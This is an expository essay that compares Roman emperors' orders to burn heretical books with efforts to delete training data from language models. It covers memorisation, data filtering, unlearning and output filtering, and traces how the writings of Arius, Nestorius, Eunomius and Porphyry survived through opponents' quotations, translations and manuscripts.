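# Deleting named texts: book burning in late antiquity and the removal of training data from language models

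## What does it mean to delete a text from a corpus or a model?

Roman emperors of the fourth and fifth centuries ordered their subjects to burn the writings of Christian teachers whom the church had condemned. Constantine, the first Christian emperor, issued such an order against the priest Arius. In the order, which survives in English as *Part of an edict against Arius and his followers*, he demands that nothing remain even to remind anyone of Arius. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also delete chosen texts. They remove listed documents from the training corpus, the text a model learns from, because the documents might help someone build a weapon, or contain private details, or belong to a publisher who objects. Their motives have little in common with Constantine's, but the emperor and the developers both start from a named set of texts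 and want some effect of those texts to disappear. How far either succeeds depends a good deal on which effect that is.

### Arius and Nestorius

Arius (died 336) was a priest in Alexandria, Egypt. He taught that God the Father had created the Son, so that the Son had not always existed and ranked below the Father. His bishop, Alexander, held that the Son was as eternal as the Father and of the same substance. In 325 Constantine summoned a council of bishops to Nicaea, in what is now Turkey, and the council sided with Alexander and condemned Arius.

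Nestorius was archbishop of Constantinople a century later, from 428 to 431. The dispute over his teaching concerned a different question, how Christ could be both God and man. *From Latin to Greek and Back Again* (Livorsi, 2025), a study of an imperial law against Nestorius's followers, explains that he thought the divine and human natures remained separate within one person. He also thought Mary should be called "bearer of Christ" and not "bearer of God", because she gave birth to the incarnate Christ and not to the eternal Word of God. His opponents, led by Cyril of Alexandria, accused him of preaching two Christs, one divine and one human, and the Council of Ephesus condemned him in 431. Some of Nestorius's own writings survive, so historians know that he rejected the charge. Anyone who had only Cyril's account would think Nestorius had preached two Christs.

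The words "Arian" and "Nestorian" need the same caution, since both began as opponents' labels. The people whom their enemies called Arians were a loose coalition united mainly by dislike of the creed adopted at Nicaea, not a single party gathered around Arius's books. Brock, in *Nestorianism*, describes "Nestorian" as a polemical term for anyone who insisted strictly on two natures in Christ. It was later applied to the Church of the East, whose teaching Brock thinks it misdescribes. Adams (2021), in *Nestorius and Nestorianism*, reckons that most Christians in Asia belonged to that church from the end of the fifth century into the thirteenth. Emperors chose labels too. Constantine wanted Arius's followers called Porphyrians, after a pagan philosopher, and Theodosius II wanted Nestorius's followers called Simonians, after the magician Simon Magus. Livorsi knows of no other text that uses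 "Simonians" in this sense. Labels like these do not identify a definite set of books, and developers face a similar difficulty when they try to decide which documents belong to a subject.

### How a model learns from text

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To process a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model whose corpus included fairy tales, which will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a". To write at length, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

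The weights start out useless, and training improves them. The program takes a passage from the corpus, has the model predict each next token, and compares the prediction with the token that follows. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this general procedure, which is repeated over billions or trillions of examples.

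Training on a passage makes many tiny changes to the model's weights, on top of the changes from every other passage. The program never stores a copy of the passage itself. Most of what the model accumulates is general, such as grammar, widely repeated facts and the usual structure of a news report. But some passages affect the weights enough that the model can reproduce them word for word.

Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a piece of its training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Memorisation happens during training. Extraction happens later, when a user intentionally gets the model to produce the copy. The model regurgitates the text whenever it produces the copy, whether or not the user intended it.

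A little arithmetic shows why long exact copies are telling. The probability that a model produces a given passage y₁, y₂, … yₙ after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole passage about six times in ten. If it gives each one 0.5, which is already a good guess, the chance falls below one in a quadrillion. A model that is only fluent will therefore hardly ever produce a long, unpredictable passage exactly.

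The common test for memorisation is verbatim completion, in which researchers give a model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues with exactly the words of the original. They usually supply 50 tokens and check the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). However, a model may complete a predictable passage, such as a legal disclaimer or an alphabetical list of the American states, without having memorised that text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the probability of the suspected passage with the probabilities of similar passages that the model cannot have seen. Only a probability above those of the unseen passages counts as evidence of memorisation.

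Failing to extract a passage from a model is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. The passage can have a probability far above that of unseen text but still far too low for anyone to see it in the output. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat what users can extract as only part of what the model has memorised. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) also points out that prompting a model cannot produce a full list of the text it has memorised, and compares that text to the contents of a music CD or an ancient papyrus that has yet to be decoded.

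The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model contains texts by saying that a toothpick contains the day's *New York Times*, provided one measures its length finely enough and translates the digits into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the toothpick's text comes from the instructions for measuring it, and that the same trick would find any text at all. Some texts can be extracted from a model while others cannot, whatever the prompt, and those that come out word for word contain material that the prompt did not supply. That seems right, but the comparison with papyrus is weaker in the respect that matters most for deletion. A censor can cut a line out of a papyrus, whereas the weights that reproduce one passage also help to produce many others. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody has a clean way to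 find a single training document in the weights and delete it, as one would delete a record from a database.

### Four things a deletion may aim at

In an invented example, a regional newspaper reports that the ferry *Marguerite* has struck the pier at a small harbour, injuring two passengers. The ship's engineer tells the reporter that he twice warned the owners about a sticking steering valve. Years later the engineer wants the article gone, and a developer agrees to delete it. The request could have any of four targets, so it is unclear what the developer has agreed to delete.

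**Copies** are the physical or digital objects that contain the text, such as the file on the newspaper's server, a cutting in a drawer, or the document in the training corpus. Book burning is deletion of this kind. Success is easy to define, since a copy either exists or does not, but it is hard to achieve because somebody has to find every copy. Another website may have reposted the article with a new headline and without its last paragraph, and a search for exact matches would miss this near-duplicate. The text may also be available to a chatbot from outside the model's weights, since many chatbots can search the web or keep notes from earlier conversations. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of the model alone cannot establish removal from these outside stores. A chatbot whose model was not trained on the ferry article might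 still look it up.

**The exact wording** of a text can partly survive after every complete copy is lost. If a rival newspaper quoted two paragraphs of the interview, those paragraphs are a fragment, a piece of a lost work preserved in another work. For a model, the test is whether it produces the article's second and third sentences when given the first. The wording can also be lost while everything the article reported survives in other people's words.

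Whether a fact disappears with the article depends on what other texts contain. The collision is a shared fact, which survives because the coastguard's register and two other newspapers also record it. The engineer's warnings are a unique fact if he told only this reporter about them, and they disappear with the article. An inferred fact is stated nowhere else but can be worked out from other texts. Suppose the article said that the ferry was out of service until May. A reader could still infer this from the harbour's timetable, which lists no sailings before then. Bogen and colleagues describe a more troubling case of inference, in which a developer retrains a model without one person's data. When a user then enters that person's address and age, the model uses what it learned from similar people to produce a correct statement about the person's health.

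**The ability to work with the subject.** A model that has read widely about ships can explain how a sticking valve might cause a collision and who might be liable. The *Marguerite* article contributed almost nothing to that ability, so deleting it will have almost no effect. To remove the ability, a developer would have to remove the whole subject, and it is unclear whether that means all ferry accidents or all of marine engineering. Bogen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with Spiderman. Removing only pictures of the character is too narrow, while removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue is absurdly broad.

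A model can also keep an ability after it stops repeating the text it learned from. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model. Even if the developer later stopped the model from repeating any of those solutions, the model might still be better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on them.

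### Three moments at which a developer can act

The earliest time to delete a text is before training, when the developer can filter the data, which means removing documents or passages from the corpus. A program can search the corpus at this stage because it is still text. If the filter removes every copy of the ferry article, including near-duplicates, the article cannot have influenced the weights. This guarantee doesn't extend to the coastguard's register, which is still in the corpus.

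After training, a developer can attempt unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The usual standard is the retraining baseline, a model trained from scratch on the same corpus without the removed data. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained on D, the whole corpus, without F, the part to forget. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same corpus give different weights. Exact unlearning therefore requires the distribution of models the procedure could produce to match the distribution retraining could produce. Approximate unlearning allows a stated distance between the two, which researchers may measure in the weights or in the models' behaviour.

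Judged by this baseline, a successful deletion need not leave the model silent. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, cite a measure that makes the point well. For a single training example it is the difference between two probabilities:

memorisation score = P(correct answer, trained with the example) − P(correct answer, trained without it)

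The definition is written for models that sort things into classes, but it can also be applied to language models. Suppose a model answers correctly that the *Marguerite* hit the pier with probability 0.95, and that the probability would be 0.94 if the model had been trained without the article. For the engineer's warnings, the two figures might be 0.60 and 0.02. Unlearning should lower each probability to the second figure, which barely changes the answer about the collision but removes almost all knowledge of the warnings. A model that no longer reported the collision at all would fail to match this baseline, and so would one that still reproduced the interview.

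Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" means. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for the removal of a precisely listed set of documents. Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining", and use "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour of which the listed documents are only samples. Both groups want anyone who claims a deletion to state the baseline. The engineer's request is for a model trained without one article. An official who fears sabotage wants a model that never saw any text on disabling a ship's steering, including texts that no one has listed.

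There are two objections to using a retrained model as the baseline. The first is that retraining a large model costs so much that the baseline often does not exist. Yoon and colleagues accept this and ask for an openly stated substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the data went in. The second is that the person who asked for the deletion may not care about baselines. Perhaps the engineer only wants chatbots to stop repeating his name, and a perfectly retrained model might still repeat it from the rival newspaper. This objection is sound, and Yoon and colleagues grant that keeping a model from disclosing something is often enough. But that is a different goal from deletion, and evidence that a model meets one goal is poor evidence that it meets the other.

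The last moment to intervene is at the output, where a filter blocks certain questions or answers. The filter has to recognise what it blocks, so an operator who wants to keep the engineer's name out of every answer must keep that name on file. Constantine similarly could not outlaw the memory of Arius without naming him. Courts and regulators sometimes accept this kind of blocking, although it leaves the weights unchanged and so removes nothing from the model.

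Unlearning and blocking are harder to separate in practice than the three moments suggest. The survey *SoK* (2025) distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it. Suppression can act on the user's question, the model's intermediate calculations or the final scores used to pick a token. A developer can also train a model to reply "I don't know" whenever the *Marguerite* comes up. This training changes the weights but may leave most of what the model learned from the article in place. For the engineer, filtering the corpus addresses the next model but not the one already in use. An output filter could work the same afternoon, but only for people who reach the model through the developer's own service, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without it.

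## What did the emperors order to be burned?

Romans burned religious books long before they had Christian emperors. *La quema de libros heréticos* (Escribano Paño, 2012) lists cases starting in 181 BC, when the Senate condemned books attributed to Numa, a legendary early king. In 302 the emperor Diocletian ordered his officials to burn the leaders of the Manichaeans, followers of a religion from Persia, along with their scriptures. The following February he ordered them to burn Christian books too. Constantine's measure against Arius came barely a generation later, and many of the bishops who received it must have remembered imperial officials burning Christian books.

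### Constantine against Arius

Constantine ordered anyone who found a work by Arius to burn it, so that nothing would remain as a reminder of him. Anyone caught hiding one was to be put to death. As a precedent, Constantine cited the philosopher Porphyry, who had written against the Christians and had been punished, Constantine said, with a ruined reputation and the destruction of his books. Escribano Paño dates the order against Porphyry's books to 324, shortly before the Council of Nicaea.

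Historians disagree about when Constantine issued the edict against Arius. Hans-Georg Opitz, who edited the Greek text in the 1930s, dated it to 333, and *Part of an edict against Arius and his followers* keeps that date. *Imperial edict against Arius and his followers (Dok. 28)* gives late 325. The dating depends partly on two couriers, Syncletius and Gaudentius. A heading in Athanasius's copy names them as the bearers of the edict, and they also carried a long, abusive letter from Constantine to Arius. Opitz concluded that Constantine had composed both documents at the same time. Uta Heil dates both to the months after Nicaea. In Heil's reconstruction, which *Letter of Emperor Constantine to Arius (Dok.27)* adopts, the letter gave Arius a last chance to recant, and Constantine issued the edict when he did not.

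Simperl, in *Das Nachleben von Konstantins Arianeredikt*, notes that Timothy Barnes and Hanns Christof Brennecke also date the edict to soon after the council, although they disagree about other dates in the controversy. Simperl's own work makes the couriers less useful as evidence. A note about delivery does not belong in a public edict, so an editor probably borrowed the heading from a neighbouring letter, in which case the couriers cannot support either date. The earlier date still seems better, because it places the edict with the other attacks on Arius that Constantine sent out after Nicaea.

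### Arcadius against the Eunomians

By the end of the fourth century the emperors had other targets. Eunomius, a bishop of Cyzicus in what is now north-western Turkey, taught one of the most radical versions of the view that the Son ranked below the Father. He died in exile in the winter of 396–397. On 4 March 398 the emperor Arcadius, prompted by his chamberlain Eutropius, issued a law against the clergy of Eunomius's followers and of the Montanists, a prophetic movement from Asia Minor. It survives as law 16.5.34 of the Theodosian Code, the collection of imperial laws published in 438. Arcadius expelled these clergy from the cities and threatened to deport them if they held meetings in the countryside. An estate manager who allowed such a meeting faced execution, and a landowner who knew of it and kept quiet would lose the estate.

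Arcadius identified the forbidden books by their content, whereas Constantine had identified them by their author. He ordered his officials to search shrewdly and without delay for books containing the doctrine and substance of all the sects' crimes, and to burn them in front of judges. Anyone convicted of hiding one was to die for keeping harmful books written with *maleficium*, or harmful magic.

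Eunomius wrote theology, and no earlier law had treated heretical books as books of magic. Escribano Paño argues that Arcadius's court chose the charge of magic because earlier measures had failed and because Eunomians held posts among the palace chamberlains and in the offices that drafted laws. The charge also carried established penalties. The *Sentences* of Paul, a legal handbook whose authority Constantine had confirmed, banned owning books of magic. Officials were to burn the books in public, confiscate the owner's property and deport him, or execute him if he was of low rank. In 385 a court at Trier had convicted a Spanish bishop, Priscillian, of *maleficium* (sorcery), and he was beheaded. Eunomius's opponents had also made the charge easier to bring. Gregory of Nyssa accused him of turning theology into "technology", meaning a display of technique in argument, and the Greek word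 *techne* could also suggest sorcery.

### Theodosius II against Nestorius and Porphyry

The law of 3 August 435 against Nestorius, number 16.5.66 in the Theodosian Code, is milder. Theodosius II forbade his subjects to own, read or copy the books Nestorius had written against the orthodox and against the decisions of the Council of Ephesus. Officials were to search for these books and burn them publicly. Theodosius also prohibited Nestorius's followers from meeting and everyone else from lending them a house or field to meet in. The penalty was confiscation of property, and the law does not mention death. In the longer Greek version, he says that once the root of impiety is gone, "the simple and easily-deceived populace" will never find any seed of error.

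Elio Dovere, a historian of Roman law, dates this law to 436. Livorsi keeps the date of 435 because the copy in the Code ends with a date in Theodosius's fifteenth consulship. The Greek copy has lost its dating formula, so it can't be used to check the year.

In February 448 Theodosius issued another order, preserved as 1.1.3 in Justinian's Code, a sixth-century collection. According to Acerbi's *Eterodossia e coercitio imperiale nei Concili Ecumenici del V secolo*, he first ordered his officials to burn pagan works against Christianity, in particular Porphyry's *Against the Christians*. Constantine had described Porphyry's writings as destroyed more than 120 years earlier, but copies had survived. Acerbi describes the pagan works as circulating among the aristocrats of Constantinople, and calls Porphyry's the best-known attack of its kind between the fourth and sixth centuries. The renewed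 order alone would not prove that copies were in circulation, because a ruler may repeat a ban for show.

Theodosius then ordered Christian writings to be burned if they did not plainly and openly agree with the faith set out at Nicaea and Ephesus and by Cyril of Alexandria, who had died four years before. This covered far more than the works of one man. An official could identify a book by Arius from the name at its head, if the owner had not removed it, but to apply the rule of 448 he had to judge the book's theology. Read literally, the rule condemned ambiguous books as well as hostile ones. Laymen who followed Nestorius faced a formal curse by the church, and clergy who did so faced expulsion from its communion. Theodosius also encouraged people to inform on sympathisers. He no longer called Nestorius's followers Simonians, the name he had imposed on them in 435.

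### What the burning was for, and who searched

Burning books could serve several purposes, and only eliminating a text required the authorities to find every copy. Escribano Paño, who draws on Daniel Sarefield's studies of Roman book burning, treats it partly as a rite of purification, in which fire cleansed a community of the pollution of heresy. It was also a warning, because the flames recalled execution by burning, a Roman penalty for grave crimes. And people who gave up their books for burning publicly broke with their old beliefs, as the converts at Ephesus do in the Acts of the Apostles when they burn their books of magic. The emperor Honorius relied on this last meaning in 409, when, according to *Imperial Laws and Letters Involving Religion, AD 395-431*, he ordered the exile of all astrologers except those who burned their books before a bishop and became Christians.

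One pile of books burned in a public square was enough for any of these purposes. Removing every copy of a text was much harder, and educated Romans knew it. Tacitus wrote that when a fellow historian's books were burned under Tiberius, people hid copies and later published them. He laughed at rulers who thought their power could stop later generations from remembering, and added that punishing writers increases their authority.

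The best evidence of searches concerns books outside these laws. In 371–372, after a conspiracy trial at Antioch, officials took heaps of books from private houses and burned them before the judges as forbidden works. The historian Ammianus says that most were about law and the liberal arts, and that the authorities wanted to soften public anger at the executions. John Chrysostom, who lived through it, describes soldiers hunting for culprits and arresting people on suspicion. If the bishop's biographer can be trusted, soldiers and townspeople at Gaza in 402 searched houses for idols and pagan books and burned what they found, after which about 300 pagans converted. These accounts show that the authorities could search a city when they wanted to, although the search at Antioch was meant to find books of magic and most of the books burned there had nothing to do with it.

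There is much less evidence that the laws against heretical writings were carried out. Simperl considers it uncertain how much burning took place under Constantine. Wolfgang Speyer, who wrote a history of book destruction in antiquity, found cases of people destroying Arian books, but none from Constantine's reign. Escribano Paño infers from the wording of the law of 398 that searchers, probably soldiers, were meant to go from house to house, but knows of no account of such searches and of nobody charged with *maleficium* for keeping a book by Eunomius. Eunomius's works survive only through his opponents, but this is weak evidence that the burning succeeded, because ancient books could also disappear when nobody copied them.

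Few court records survive from this period, so the lack of known trials does not prove that there were none. Later laws are better evidence. In July 399, sixteen months after threatening death for hiding a book, Arcadius allowed Eunomians to give away and receive property again, though not to assemble. In 410 Honorius and Theodosius II restricted their inheritances once more. Emperors would probably not have kept changing the property rights of a group that no longer existed. Acerbi also takes the silence of other sources to mean that courts seldom applied the penalties for heresy. Simperl reads Constantine's edict mainly as rhetoric that let the emperor insult Arius and distance himself from him in public.

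### Emperors who changed their minds

Constantine had reason to want that distance. Before Nicaea he had tried to reconcile Arius with Bishop Alexander by treating their quarrel as minor. At the council he had helped to restore Eusebius of Caesarea, whom an earlier synod had suspended for sympathising with Arius. Simperl suggests that the emperor now had to show the bishops of the Greek East that he did not secretly support Arius.

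Within about ten years of Nicaea, Constantine was pressing the church of Alexandria to readmit people he had condemned. Arius may have died before the emperor's quarrel over this with Athanasius, Alexander's successor, reached its height, but his supporters were still alive. Constantine's son Constantius II, and later the emperor Valens, went further and backed creeds that the defenders of Nicaea called Arian. Athanasius was in exile from 356 to 362, hiding in Alexandria and the Egyptian desert. Officials under Constantius had little to gain by hunting for Arius's books, even though Constantine's edict had ordered them burned.

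Theodosius I returned to the Nicene side after 379. In 383 he asked the leaders of the rival groups for written statements of belief, and tore up those that he thought divided the Trinity. His grandson Theodosius II welcomed Nestorius as bishop of Constantinople and at first blamed Cyril for the quarrel. Months of campaigning by Cyril's party and the intervention of a respected monk named Dalmatius changed his mind. Even then, Nestorius at first only went back to his monastery. Livorsi connects the harsher measures of the mid-430s with eastern bishops' stubborn resistance to the council's outcome.

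In 449 Theodosius endorsed a second council at Ephesus, whose leaders condemned anyone who spoke of two natures in Christ after the incarnation. He died the next year, and in 451 the Council of Chalcedon overturned that decision. In these decades the same book could be orthodox under one emperor, criminal under the next and respectable again later.

### How the laws themselves survived

The edicts survived because people kept finding uses for them. Simperl traces Constantine's edict to a set of documents about Nicaea that the church of Alexandria compiled while it was refusing to readmit Arius's supporters. These documents reminded the emperor of his earlier views. About twenty years later Athanasius added the edict, with other documents, to his treatise on the decisions of Nicaea. The church historian Socrates copied it from Athanasius in the fifth century, and another historian, Sozomen,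 paraphrased Socrates.

Simperl uses an editorial slip to sort the surviving versions. Athanasius's copy ends with a kindly greeting, "God will watch over you, beloved brothers", which is out of place in a law that threatens death. An editor probably took it from one of the letters alongside. Socrates's version and an Ethiopic translation both have most of the greeting, so Simperl derives them from Athanasius's copy. A Latin translation in a manuscript at Verona lacks it, although the translator kept a similar greeting in the letter just before. The Latin version therefore seems to go back to the older Alexandrian documents.

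Two Syriac translations, an Armenian translation and a second Latin translation also lack the greeting, and they give the emperor a plainer title. All four come from collections of church law, and the older Syriac version is from a collection translated in 500 or 501. Simperl concludes that they descend from a copy that had not passed through Alexandria. This counts against Heinrich Kraft's 1955 argument that Athanasius forged the edict, because a forgery by Athanasius would be hard to reconcile with copies that did not come from him. Kraft thought that the death penalty was out of character for Constantine and that the name "Porphyrians" was little more than a joke.

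The second Latin translator misread Constantine's word for a reminder of Arius, *hypomnema*, which can also mean a treatise, and translated it as *commentarius*. Readers of this version learned that Constantine wanted none of Arius's commentaries to remain, a much narrower aim than leaving no reminder of him. In the oldest manuscript, from the late eighth century, the edict stands directly before a list of approved and rejected books. Simperl thinks the compiler was interested in how to deal with heretical literature.

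Theodosius issued the law of 435 in Latin and Greek, but the full Latin text is lost. The editors of the Theodosian Code kept the commands and penalties and cut most of the rhetoric, including the explanation of why the books had to be burned. The complete Greek version survives among the acts of the Council of Ephesus. Livorsi shows that its word order follows Latin habits, so it is probably a translation of the Latin original. He also uses rhythm to find the editors' cuts. Imperial drafters liked to end their clauses with set patterns of stressed syllables, and where the Code's version breaks the pattern, the Greek tends to have extra words.

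In the sixth century two people translated the Greek back into Latin. One, working around 550, went word for word and in one place misread the Greek, calling Nestorius "hidden" instead of "condemned". Rusticus, a deacon of Rome living in a monastery in Constantinople, corrected this version between 564 and 566 using a better manuscript. He noted in the margin that the monastery's copy described the Simonians as people who turned away from Christ's poverty. Somebody had forgotten why Theodosius compared Nestorius to Simon Magus and assumed the law was about simony, the buying and selling of church offices.

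The other version is a falsification. It appears in the acts of the Council of Constantinople of 553, where the emperor Justinian wanted the bishops to condemn Nestorius's teacher, Theodore of Mopsuestia, who had died in 428. Theodosius's law had condemned only Nestorius. The falsified version added Theodore and Theodore's teacher, Diodore, and introduced a death penalty. Pelagius, another Roman deacon, found the law quoted in a pamphlet, checked it against Justinian's Code and pointed out that the Code did not mention Theodore. Under Justinian's rule of 529, anyone who cited an old law in court in a form that differed from the Code was guilty of forgery. Justinian made Pelagius pope in 556, and Pelagius spent much of his papacy disowning what he had written. Thirty years later, a later pope, Pelagius II, quoted the falsified law at length to bishops who had broken with Rome, alongside passages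 from Cyril and Augustine.

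## How did the condemned writings survive?

Clerks and bishops copied the emperors' laws because they had a use for them. The condemned books survived in large part because similar people needed them as evidence against their authors. Other readers translated the books, attributed them to safer authors or copied them into the margins of other works. The text of a few pages survived even after scribes scraped it off and wrote over it.

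### Quotation by opponents

Arius's only known theological work is the *Thalia*, or "Banquet", which set out his teaching in verse. No manuscript survives, and the longest fragments are quoted in two works by Athanasius, who spent much of his life opposing Arius's supporters. Corti (2008), in *Il prologo della «Thalia» di Ario in Atanasio*, dates *Against the Arians* to 339–340, when Athanasius was in exile in Rome, and *On the Synods* to around 360, when he was hiding in Egypt. By then a generation had passed since Constantine ordered Arius's works burned, but Athanasius could still quote about forty lines of the *Thalia*.

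Athanasius called these lines the "Blasphemies of Arius" and presumably chose them because they would offend. They are mostly about how far the Son falls short of the Father. Rowan Williams, who wrote a monograph on Arius, suspects that a passage on the Holy Spirit is missing from the middle. Nobody knows how long the whole poem was. The theologian Christopher Stead guessed between 100 and 500 lines, and Corti treats so wide a range as an admission that Stead could not estimate the length.

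The poem's verse form makes it easier to tell Arius's own words from a hostile summary. In *Against the Arians*, Athanasius copies out a seven-line prologue in which Arius says that he learned from wise men taught by God and has suffered much for God's glory. The lines scan, and their first letters spell *kata tou*. Rewording the start of a line would probably have spoiled the acrostic, so most scholars accept the seven lines as a true copy. But *kata tou* means "against the", which looks like the beginning of a longer phrase, so Athanasius may have stopped copying partway through. Corti thinks the seven lines make complete sense as they stand and that it is impossible to say whether there were more.

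The forty lines in *On the Synods* have no acrostic to protect them, and scholars disagree about their metre. Athanasius says that Arius used the metre of Sotades, a poet of the third century BC who wrote erotic verse, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. The classicist Martin West corrected the text heavily to make the lines scan, while another scholar, Palumbo Stracca, needed hardly any changes. Palumbo Stracca's result is stronger evidence, because an editor who rewrites a line until it scans can't then use the metre as proof that Arius wrote it. Charles Kannengiesser has repeatedly attributed the lines to a radical Arian of the late 350s, but according to Corti he has persuaded nobody.

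Athanasius reports some of the same ideas in both works, so readers can compare his versions. In the verses, Arius promises to explain how the Son sees the invisible Father, and writes that the Son does so by the power with which God can see, and in his "own measures". Athanasius repeats the phrase about measures in the prose of *Against the Arians*, but puts it after a flat denial that the Word can see or know his Father perfectly, and adds that the Son's knowledge is limited as ours is. He more or less keeps Arius's phrase, but places it in a list of the Son's limits, whereas Arius used it to explain what the Son can see.

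Another line survived with less damage. The statement that the Son does not know his own essence appears in both works in almost identical Greek. Only the verses add the reason, that the Son exists by the Father's will.

Agreement between two works by Athanasius shows at most that he used the same copy or notes for both. Arius's letter to Bishop Alexander is a better check, and Athanasius transcribes it in *On the Synods*, straight after the verses. In the letter, Arius calls the Son a perfect creature of God, but not like one of the creatures. In *Against the Arians*, Athanasius says Arius taught that the Word is one of the creatures. Arius was trying to placate his bishop when he wrote the letter, and may have been blunter in the poem. Even so, a reader who had only Athanasius's summary would not learn that Arius had made this qualification.

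Athanasius also treated the writings of Arius's allies as interchangeable with Arius's own. In one place he attributes a single passage to both Arius's *Thalia* and a handbook by Asterius, a sophist from Cappadocia. The passage is by Asterius, and Athanasius credits it to him alone in two other places.

Arius's admirers preserved less of the *Thalia* than this enemy did. Philostorgius, a historian who sided with Arius, says that Arius sought a popular audience, and mentions sailors, merchants and millers. Corti connects them with Arius's church, which probably stood in the harbour district of Alexandria. Some of them may have known the poem by heart, but nobody wrote it down from their recitation.

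Three of Arius's letters are better preserved because at least two ancient authors copied each of them. One is to Eusebius of Nicomedia, his most powerful supporter, one is to Alexander, and one is to Constantine, with a profession of faith. Corti infers a fourth letter from Constantine's abusive reply, which is now the main evidence for it.

Opponents had a reason to quote accurately, since a reader with another copy could expose a misquotation. In his *Preface to Nestor's Sermons*, written around 430, Marius Mercator calls the texts of Nestorius blasphemous and says he wants his fellow Latin speakers to reject them. He explains that he translated them word for word where he could, so that nobody could prove him a falsifier, and apologises for the ugly Latin that resulted. Such a motive protects the wording of a quotation, but an opponent could still choose misleading passages or cut one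 off just before its qualification.

Most of what survives of Nestorius's preaching is in pieces of this kind. Friedrich Loofs collected the Greek and Syriac remains in 1905. Abramowski (1995), in *Histoire de la recherche sur Nestorius et le nestorianisme*, says that Loofs was the first to reunite the scattered fragments of several sermons, using their headings and other features, and that a portrait of the preacher began to emerge only then.

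Eunomius's writings survived in better condition, again because of the people who attacked him. Basil of Caesarea answered his *Apology* in the 360s by quoting it a passage at a time. Later copyists put the whole *Apology* into manuscripts of Basil's reply, where readers could compare the two. Eunomius responded with an *Apology for the Apology*. Basil died at about the time it appeared, and his brother Gregory of Nyssa took over the argument. This second work survives only in the passages that Gregory chose to attack. The law of 398 applied to both books, so it can't explain why only the first is complete.

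A reply can't preserve the text it quotes if the reply is also lost. Methodius, Eusebius of Caesarea and Apollinaris of Laodicea all wrote long answers to Porphyry's *Against the Christians*, and none of them survives. What remains of Porphyry's book comes largely from authors who were writing about other subjects. Jerome, in his commentary on the Book of Daniel, reports Porphyry's argument that Daniel was written in the second century BC, after the events it claims to predict. Most modern scholars agree with that date. Jerome did not, but he recorded the argument well enough for later readers to judge it.

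Much of the rest of Porphyry's book is disputed. In 1916 the historian Adolf von Harnack published a collection of 97 fragments, about half of which he took from a dialogue by a Christian called Macarius Magnes. Harnack believed that the objections of the dialogue's unnamed pagan critic went back to Porphyry, but many later scholars have doubted it. Nobody can check the objections against Porphyry's text, because it is lost, so how much of the book counts as surviving depends on how strict an editor is.

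### Translation beyond the emperor's reach

Nestorius's longest surviving book is a defence of himself that he finished in exile in Egypt. The Greek original is lost, but the text survives in a Syriac translation that belonged to the Church of the East, whose heads lived in the Persian empire, where Theodosius's law had no force. English readers know it as *The Bazaar of Heracleides*, the title of Driver and Hodgson's translation (1925).

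Scholars place the book within a year or two of 451. Nestorius mentions the death of Theodosius II in July 450, but not the next emperor, Marcian, or the Council of Chalcedon, which met in October 451. Bevan (2007), in *The Last Days of Nestorius in the Syriac Sources*, concludes that he finished in September or October 450. Driver and Hodgson report that an earlier scholar, J. F. Bethune-Baker, preferred 451 or 452 because the book refers to the flight of Dioscorus, a bishop whom the Council of Chalcedon deposed. The book ends with a prophecy of the Vandals' sack of Rome in 455, which Bevan thinks a supporter added.

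Greek copies of Nestorius's works still circulated long after the law of 435. Paul Bedjan, who edited the Syriac translation, dated it to about 535, so the translator could still find a Greek copy a century after the law. In the preface, the translator addresses someone who had made a long journey from East to West, which may be how the copy reached Persia. Bevan thinks the historian Evagrius, writing inside the empire at the end of the sixth century, had read at least two books by Nestorius and a collection of his letters.

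Copies of Nestorius's works in Persia were safe from the emperor's officials, but they could still be lost in other ways. In the fourteenth century the Church of the East had more of his works than survive today. Ebedjesu, a bishop of Nisibis who compiled a list of Syriac literature, knew six in translation: the *Tragedy* (an account of Nestorius's misfortunes), the *Book of Heracleides*, a letter to Cosmas, a liturgy, a book of letters and a book of sermons. Driver and Hodgson report that only the liturgy and the *Book of Heracleides* are still known. The Syriac translator had also mentioned a work called *Theopaschites*, which was already missing from Ebedjesu's list.

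Only one manuscript of the *Book of Heracleides* survived into the nineteenth century. It dated from the eleventh or twelfth century and belonged to the patriarch of the Church of the East at Kotchanes, in the mountains of Kurdistan. Much of the damage to it happened in 1843, when a Kurdish chief, Bedr Khan Bey, massacred Christians in the region. Bedjan worked from copies and estimated the losses from the blank pages and brief notes that the copyists had left. He put the three largest gaps at about 55, 42 and 36 pages, or about 133 in total, compared with about 520 pages of printed Syriac text. There were also smaller gaps where age had made the writing unreadable.

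Pearse (2006) reconstructs the manuscript's later history in *Preface to the online edition*. In 1889 a priest named Oshana copied it, secretly and in haste, for the library of the American missionaries at Urmia in north-western Persia, leaving blank spaces where the manuscript was damaged. Scribes then made copies of his copy, which went to Strasbourg, Harvard and members of an English mission, one of whom took his copy home to Cambridge. Bedjan obtained another copy, made at least partly from the patriarch's manuscript itself, and published his edition in 1910.

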